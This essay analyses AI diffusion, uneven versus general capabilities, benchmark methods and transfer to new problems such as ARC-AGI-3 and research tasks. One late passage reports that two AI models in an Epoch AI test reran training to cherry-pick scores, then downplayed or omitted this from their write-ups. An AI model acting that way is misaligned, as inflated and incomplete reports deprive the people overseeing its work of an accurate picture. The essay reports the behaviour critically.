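A demonstration by Google in May 2026 suggests how much work the first layer can involve. Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that, by Google's own account, the prompt ended up many thousands of lines long. Much of the deciding may therefore have happened before the agents started. They accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

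That month Kapoor and Narayanan also clarified that slow diffusion is why they expect AI to change jobs gradually, but that they don't rely on it for protection against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For that, they rely on strengthening society's defences. A criminal could use a general AI the day it was released to attack a hospital that may need years to put the same AI to work in its billing office.

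### Faster software, new firms and the last task

Software can reach users much faster than machinery. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a difference from the past. People who joined the internet in the 1990s first had to wait for computers and connections to become affordable, and they learned to use them along the way. Now a new ability reaches everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because it removes just one of many delays.

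Newman raises a stronger version of the objection. People had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies, but a flexible enough AI might adapt itself to the job, like Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker. That would shorten the innovation and adoption stages. It would shorten diffusion less, because the hospital needs the consent of insurers and regulators.

New firms could also avoid the problem of reorganising old ones. Mounk suggested to Narayanan that companies designed around AI from the start might not need the layers of human judgment that existing companies find hard to remove. Newman adds that such firms, or countries with few regulations, could outcompete their slower rivals, citing Uber's disregard for taxi laws. This seems plausible for a company that processes insurance claims, since it could open with ten employees and take customers from existing offices. But a start-up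 can't easily build a second power grid, and a new hospital needs the same licences as an old one.

The most fundamental reply is that a fully general AI would leave no weak link. In *AI is not a normal technology* (September 2026), the pseudonymous blogger theahura argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. The last column of the table supports this reply, because multiplying output on every task by 100 multiplies total output by 100, no matter how poorly the tasks substitute for one another. Theahura also suggests that developers could reach that point by paying people to be recorded doing any job that AI can't yet do, then training the next model on the recordings.

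But if developers have to record one job after another, AI will take over work task by task, even if it eventually does all of it. Some weak links also persist for reasons other than the AI's ability. Ramani and Wang note that the London Underground still employs well-paid train drivers decades after engineers developed technology that could wholly or partly replace them. Similarly, if the law requires a doctor to approve a prescription, an AI can't issue one alone, even if it has more medical knowledge than any doctor. Such a requirement could last for decades, though a legislature could also remove it within a week.

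Newman reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to a prediction about AI and a choice they expect people to make. The prediction is that AI won't quickly become so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. Newman thinks history supports this, since microprocessors, personal computers, the internet and smartphones all inspired grand claims and then spread in the normal way. But none of those technologies felt as big to Newman at the time as AI does now, and none could do everything a person can. The choice is to keep humans supervising AI even when removing them would be faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor present their essay as advice as well as a forecast, and even good advice is weak evidence that hospital managers will keep human supervisors once a competitor has cut its costs by dismissing its clerks.

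Their forecast is also hard to test by watching AI get better. According to the September 2025 guide, a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt the thesis, because the thesis is about what happens after breakthroughs. A footnote includes the caveat that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan has offered a more practical test. According to the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, he would change his mind if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would have to handle each user's accounts, habits and permissions without a developer's help, which is much closer to what a hospital needs than a high exam score.

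## Whether AI abilities rise together or unevenly

A personal assistant that worked without any setup would be evidence of readiness. Breadth is easier to study than readiness, because developers test each new model on many standard tests, called benchmarks. A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on most of the others, as if it were more capable overall. Yet the scores also show that the best models still fail at some tasks that most people find easy.

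### Looking for a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest. He proposed that a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*, influenced all their marks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that *g* describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities somebody has. A model could in principle do a thousand unrelated jobs without having a general factor.

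Researchers look for a general factor in AI by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Suppose a hospital tests one model a year on three parts of its billing work and records the percentage of tasks each model gets right:

| Model | Writing appeals to insurers | Reading doctors' notes | Using an insurer's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| 2025 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
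| 2026 | 90 | 80 | 15 |

Here one number per model is enough to reproduce every score, because each year adds 20, 20 and 5 points. Real tables are messier, so researchers use principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model, then compares its variance with the total variance of all the tests:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\max_{w} \text{Var}\left(\sum_j w_j x_j\right)}{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j)}, \quad \text{where } \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

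Here $x_j$ is a model's score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight on that test. In the hospital's table, the three tests have variances of 400, 400 and 25. The best weights are about 0.70, 0.70 and 0.17. They give a weighted sum with a variance of 825, equal to the three tests' total, so one component explains 100% of the variation. If the three tests were unrelated and equally variable, no weighted sum could explain more than a third.

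Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used benchmark scores to build a measure of this kind, with only a few dimensions. They found that within one family of models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training adds roughly the same amount to the measure.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar analysis of a larger set of tests, drawn from the 39 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Among the dozen benchmarks with the largest weights, they ranged from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics test. If models had become better at mathematics by becoming worse at programming, some of the weights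 would probably have been negative.

Epoch AI separately ranked models on each benchmark and checked how well the rankings agreed. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 meaning no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a good guide to its rank in coding.

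This is solid evidence that abilities rise together, although the shared trend accounts for only half of the variance. Few models had been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar results. These estimates may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

### One ability or one cause

Among schoolchildren, vocabulary and shoe size are strongly correlated because both increase with age, not because a single ability produces both. Release date and training compute have a similar effect on AI models' test scores. Epoch AI warns that the correlations it found between benchmark scores depend on both factors. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The rankings of models released within a few months of each other might vary much more from test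 to test.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each of them, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. A hospital's billing AI would improve in the deep world whenever researchers made models better at physics, but in the contingent world it would improve only if somebody had paid for training on billing or something close to it.

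The best argument for the deep world comes from how developers train language models. They first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, and only afterwards teach it particular skills. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks its models' log-perplexity, a measure of how uncertain they are about the next token (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of written reasoning. OpenAI's models now score below 0.8 and have transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. The company didn't design a separate technique for each of these abilities, so a single process does seem to improve many skills. But OpenAI stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so even someone who could predict log-perplexity perfectly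 wouldn't know when a model would be able to handle insurance claims.

Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world in its second component. Models with high scores on this component were relatively good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the lowest-scoring ones came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. This is weak evidence on its own, because the component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with random data, and the models are now old. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, since that spending might be unnecessary if one ability governed everything.

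### Uneven performance

People call AI's abilities "jagged" when a model is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find equally hard or easier. According to Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the term came from a study co-authored by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped to popularise it. One of Toner's examples is an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It took payments through an app but sometimes made up the account details, so the money never arrived. It also began selling metal cubes without checking what they cost, and lost money on them.

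R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* gives examples from a yearly survey of the field. In 2025 the best model answered 93% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 81.2% for human experts. But the best model at reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. In February 2026, testers asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 42 of them recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

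Such examples are memorable, but people collect them because they are odd, and developers can fix a famous failure quickly. A more systematic approach is to use the same yardstick for many fields. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses, METR's model of success is

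$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen by clicking and typing. By the formula, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in using a screen would complete 77% of 25-minute software tasks but only about 10% of 25-minute screen tasks.

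These horizons are now well out of date, and the figure for screen use was already uncertain when it was published. In the main benchmark's own error analysis, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined, so one missing skill may have made models look bad at a whole category of work. But a gap of 40 to 100 times is too large to dismiss as noise. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. With that much uncertainty, a twofold difference between fields would mean little, but METR found differences of orders of magnitude.

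METR's comparison also strongly supports the claim that abilities rise together, since horizons were growing exponentially in every field where METR could measure them. The horizon for using a screen was doubling about as fast as the one for software. The 50-fold gap between them is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, screen use was about where software had been two years earlier.

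Self-driving cars improved more slowly, with their time horizon doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon would grow 2.3-fold in two years, while one that doubled every four months would grow 64-fold. The gap between the two fields would widen even though both were improving. However, Tesla's driving software is a specialist system, and METR had to measure it by a different method, so this is better evidence about how unevenly fields improve than about how unevenly any single model does.

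### Success rates inside OpenAI

Employees at an AI company can give agents real work instead of benchmark questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates for particular kinds of work varied much more:

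| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that serves finished models to users | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which also repeats OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the kinds of tasks they give agents as the models improved. Part of the rise since March could therefore reflect a different mix of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that supposedly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

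The table shows that agents can perform very differently on jobs in the same office, but it doesn't prove that they are jagged in the strict sense. Engineers may also find it harder to write serving code than to watch a training run, which would explain some of the difference between 79% and 25%. The reason hardly matters to a manager deciding which jobs to hand over, because either way OpenAI could leave agents to monitor its training runs but would still need engineers for its serving code.

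### Designing experiments and choosing ideas

Scientists often speak of "research taste", a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort. To do research on any problem, AI will need this as well as technical skill. Recent tests of research taste in AI models seem to contradict each other because they used different tasks.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The standard was the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the experts' scores with less than half the computing time. The size of the lead is uncertain, but the model did better than the experts at about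 a thirtieth of the cost.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found almost the reverse when they asked models to judge ideas. They had a model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers often disagreed at first, so they discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did little better than chance.

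Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The test is therefore too small to rank the models, but it suggests that they lag behind people. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, because Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that require judgment to its tests. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to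 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models seem to be much better at working on a problem somebody has chosen than at choosing one. Training by trial and error could explain this, since it needs quick scoring and it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good one. But tests of judgment usually have to treat human opinion as the right answer, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks on TASTE for disagreeing with them. Given how often the experts disagreed among themselves, some of the gap may reflect their shared tastes.

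### Guesses and misunderstandings

A benchmark that counts only correct answers can also hide differences in how reliably models flag questions they can't answer. A model that does this well is much easier to put to work.

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 100 billing questions, and each answers 60 correctly. Of the other 40, the first model answers 30 wrongly and returns "I don't know" for 10. The second answers two wrongly and returns "I don't know" for 38. The hospital could send the second model's 38 unanswered questions to a clerk, but it would have to check all 90 of the first model's answers to catch its mistakes. Two models with the same number of correct answers could therefore save the hospital very different amounts of work.

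A model can also be better at solving problems than at understanding instructions. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. The evidence is his own impression and other users' feedback, but every new use of a model depends on its ability to understand what the user wants.

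### Profiles and their limits

Researchers can respond to jaggedness by reporting a profile of abilities instead of a single total. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, gave each 10% of the marks, and compared models with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. As a hospital clerk, it could have done the sums but would have needed the new payment scheme explained again every morning. Both models are now several generations old, so the totals describe AI as of 2025.

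*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) also proposes profiles, partly because users and regulators need to know where a model is weak. A profile is clearly more useful than a total score, but somebody still has to choose what to include.

Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no set of tests can measure ability "in general". They compared the attempt to a children's story in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are oddly assorted, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. In their view, benchmarks that claim to test general vision or general language understanding have the same problem. Developers assemble them largely from whatever data is easy to get, without a theory of which tasks would represent the whole.

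Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection because they started from a theory, but that theory describes how human abilities fit together, and an AI's abilities may be organised differently. The objection also applies to Epoch AI's general factor, which summarises whatever tests researchers happen to have written. METR makes a related point about its own comparison. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train models on similar ones. Management and nursing are two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either.

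Benchmarks can still help with prediction despite this argument. If scores on thirty tests reliably predict scores on a thirty-first, forecasters can use that without believing that the tests measure intelligence. But they can't assume that the prediction will hold for tasks unlike the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

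### How both patterns can be true

In the hospital's table, a single factor explained all the variation in scores. But the 2026 model wrote 90% of the appeals correctly and completed only 15% of the tasks on the insurer's website, and the gap between those two scores had grown from 45 points to 75 in two years. Principal component analysis can't detect a gap like this, because it begins by subtracting each test's average score. It shows whether models that do better on one test also do better on most others, but not whether any model is good enough at a particular task. It also doesn't compare models with people, who could use the website without difficulty. Epoch AI's general factor is therefore compatible with METR's 50-fold gaps.

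Gaps between an AI's skills matter more when a job needs all of them at once. Suppose each claim requires the AI to read the notes, apply the rules and use the website, with independent success rates of 99%, 95% and 20%. It will complete about 19% of claims. Perfecting the first two skills raises that only to 20%, while improving the third to 60% raises it to 56%. A new model could therefore set records on dozens of benchmarks and still be almost no more useful to the accounts office than the previous one, if it is no better at using the website.

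Whether the weak spots will improve by themselves is still disputed. If they are only lagging, forecasters can treat jaggedness as a delay, like the two years by which screen use trailed software in 2025. If each one needs its own investment, some may stay weak as long as nobody thinks they are worth the money. METR's finding of exponential growth in every field favours the first view, though it comes mostly from tasks that are easy to score. The results of TASTE, a single small test, slightly favour the second, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance at judging proposals even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

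## Whether competence carries over to problems the system was not trained on

If AI needs separate investment to fix each weakness, companies will make it competent at hospital billing, drug design and grid repair one at a time. Richard Ngo called this the task-based approach in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). Developers train a system on each task they want it to do, much as engineers had to design each appliance separately even though electricity was a powerful and general technology. Ngo contrasted this with the generalisation-based approach, in which a system does well at new tasks with little or no training on them because it can use what it learned elsewhere.

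Ngo thought the task-based approach could achieve a lot but would struggle with jobs such as running a large company. A chief executive's decisions may take years to show results, so developers can't collect the huge number of scored attempts needed for training. Human chief executives rely on skills they learned in other work, and an AI would have to do the same. Ngo saw early signs of this in GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had trained them only to predict the next word, but they could do many other language tasks.

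The no free lunch theorem doesn't settle how far such skills stretch, so researchers have to test models.

### General methods and specialist systems

The history of AI gives some reason to favor general methods. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes several cases in which they overtook hand-built ones. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

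Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, whereas an expert's knowledge improves a program only once. The rules that DENDRAL's builders wrote for amines ran as much as 30,000 times faster than its general methods. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a general method would need about 15 halvings, or 30 years, to make up that difference, because $2^{15}$ is 32,768. A chemist who wanted answers within three years was therefore right to write the rules, even though the general method could eventually overtake them.

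But the lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, could only play chess. To support the God-in-a-box assumption, a general system has to beat a specialist at the specialist's own subject.

Finance provided an early test. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Slightly more than half of its training text came from financial documents. Later that year Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required several steps of arithmetic on companies' financial reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging the tone of financial news, but BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people,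 companies and places.

OpenAI probably used far more computing power to train GPT-4 than Bloomberg used for its model, so GPT-4's better results don't show that training on financial data was useless. A financial model as large as GPT-4 might have beaten it. But Bloomberg would have had to pay for that model by itself, while customers across industries were helping to pay for GPT-4.

In mathematics, too, language models have outscored specialist systems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialist system for writing proofs, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the systems took up to three days on some of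 them. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

The two contests had different problems, and Google DeepMind had given its model extra training in mathematical reasoning, along with a collection of good solutions and general advice about olympiad problems. So the general models won partly because their developers had also prepared them for the specialist's subject.

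In drug design, general and specialist systems now work together. El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* describes an experiment in which an early version of GPT-6.2 proposed small proteins that might attach to five targets linked to cancer and immune disorders. Specialist tools helped to complete and select the designs. The laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 attached to the right target, including at least one for each of the five. Later trials would need to test whether any of them helps patients. Ricón had predicted this division of work, in which a general AI would use tools like AlphaFold when appropriate rather than replace them.

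### The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

An olympiad problem always has a known solution, and any large collection of training text contains hundreds of similar problems. The September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is better evidence of transfer than success on olympiad problems, because no published solution existed for a model to learn. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Roughly 10,000 agents running on an internal OpenAI model found it. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), that model was more capable than the company's public GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra then helped put the proof into a form a computer could check.

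How much people contributed is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science. If Buckmaster is right, the agents began with a human idea about where to look, and finding such an idea can be the hardest part of solving a famous problem.

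The human contribution to the Riemann proof is clearer. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the best-known open problem in mathematics until Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Because Claude worked with an expert, the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done for somebody who knew no number theory.

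Alpöge's announcement was four pages long, but the computer-checkable version ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean. Within about a week, El País reports, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland had published the results of several independent checking programs, which accepted the proof and confirmed that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis. The second check matters because a computer can also verify a proof of the wrong statement. By the end of the month, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had explained the central steps in ordinary mathematics, which other researchers need to reuse the ideas.

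Automatic checking also helps during the search. Suppose each attempt at a difficult step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 is more than 99.99%, and a checker can pick it out almost immediately. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read thousands of plausible failures. A drug company that wanted to try 10,000 molecules would have to make and test them all.

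Developers can use the same checkers to score a model's answers to practice problems. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam expects AI to far surpass people in such fields, because machines can generate unlimited training data, check it almost perfectly and do all the work in software. The two proofs show that general-purpose models can solve problems nobody had solved before, at least with some human direction. They are much weaker evidence about hospital billing, where a model can't practise on next year's rules and no program can confirm that an appeal letter was persuasive.

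### Paying for practice

AI companies spend heavily on training their models for particular jobs. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to help teach its AI to build financial models. Other firms make training environments that imitate office software, so a model can practise filling in a form or updating a customer's record thousands of times.

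The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI Progress* (December 2025), read this spending as a sign of weak transfer. If models were close to learning as people do, he argued, developers wouldn't need to teach them in advance how to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. He described a conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a certain type of cell. The researcher thought it would be easy to train a model for this task. Patel replied that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job, and those parts differ from one laboratory to another.

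The usual reply is that practice on a wide range of tasks may teach a system to handle new ones. Dario Amodei made this argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel. The earliest GPT model learned from a narrow collection of books and didn't generalise well. GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages and began to manage tasks that nobody had trained it for. Amodei expects training by trial and error to follow the same course, so developers would need enough variety in their training environments, but not an environment for every skill. Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in selling such environments, made a similar prediction in *The Upcoming GPT-3 Moment for RL* (2025).

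A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose each training environment makes a model competent at a share $c$ of all jobs, and that the environments overlap at random. After $n$ environments, the share of jobs the model can do is

$$1 - (1 - c)^n$$

A thousand environments cover about 10% of jobs if each helps with one job in 10,000, and more than 99% if each helps with one in 200. Patel and Amodei could agree about how much companies are spending and still expect very different results, because they disagree about $c$, the share of jobs each environment helps with. The formula treats environments as a random sample of jobs, which favors Amodei's view, because environments are limited to work that can be scored automatically.

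Spending on practice is also weaker evidence of poor transfer than Patel suggests. People transfer skills well, yet hospitals still want surgeons who have practised surgery. A developer can spread the cost of practice across all its customers. If 5,000 hospitals use a model trained in a $10 million billing environment, the environment costs $2,000 per hospital, so it could be worth building even if the model would eventually have picked up billing by itself. Patel's example of the biologist is harder to answer because the cost can't be shared, since nobody else needs a model that knows how one laboratory prepares its slides.

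### Inventing a training method

One way to measure transfer is to give a model a problem whose solution appeared after its training data ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. Human researchers had recently published a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours on AI chips, but no internet access. The models had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

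Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the two methods after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Epoch AI put Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

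The models also reported better results than they had achieved. When they got stuck, both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If the scores of identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above a typical run, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. A company that used such agents for research would need people to check everything.

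Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and remembered details of it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human technique, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. If a model struggles to carry out a method it already knows, weak transfer can't fully explain its poor score.

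*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, found a similar weakness in agents given two questions that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. The essay attributes the agents' failure to a lack of creativity and judgment, and leaves open whether more targeted training could fix this.

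On one research problem, however, agents were far better than people. Anthropic asked them how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

Here a weak model teaches a strong one. The gap is the difference between the teacher's score and the best possible score, which is what the student would achieve if it learned from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents recovered 0.97 of it within five days, for about $18,000.

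Epoch AI's problem also had numerical scores, so agents don't always do well when a computer can score their work. The human results used for comparison also differed. Anthropic's researchers had a week to adjust methods from earlier papers, whereas Epoch AI compared its models with an invention that had succeeded well enough to publish. Both studies are small, but together they suggest that a model's success on one unfamiliar research problem is a poor predictor of its success on the next. OpenAI similarly found that its agents' success rates varied enormously from one kind of research task to another.

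### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of transfer that developers now use. It consists of 135 simple games, and the player isn't told the rules or the goal of any of them. The player has to press buttons, notice what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The games need no knowledge of language or culture, so a model can't get far by remembering facts. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The score depends partly on how few actions a player needs, so a model gets little credit for finding the answer by chance after many tries.

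When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By the summer GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

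Those scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple set-up. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives detailed results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

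| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when a game gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapted harness with no reasoning effort beat the standard one at maximum effort by 34 points. The best run on the adapted harness was also cheaper.

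This gap is encouraging evidence for transfer. The model was the same in both columns, so most of the points it lost on the standard harness must reflect trouble keeping track of what it had learned, not an inability to learn it. At maximum effort on the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That is a remarkable result by François Chollet's measure of intelligence, which is based on how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill.

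The gap is less encouraging about whether a model would be ready to work on a new problem at once. Nobody designed the adapted harness for these particular games, and a hospital could use the same memory features, but somebody has to know that they matter. OpenAI admits in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled it at first, because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. On one game, Sol couldn't get past the first level with the official harness but completed all six with OpenAI's. A hospital's IT department would know less about the model than OpenAI does, and might easily conclude from similar results that the model was no good.

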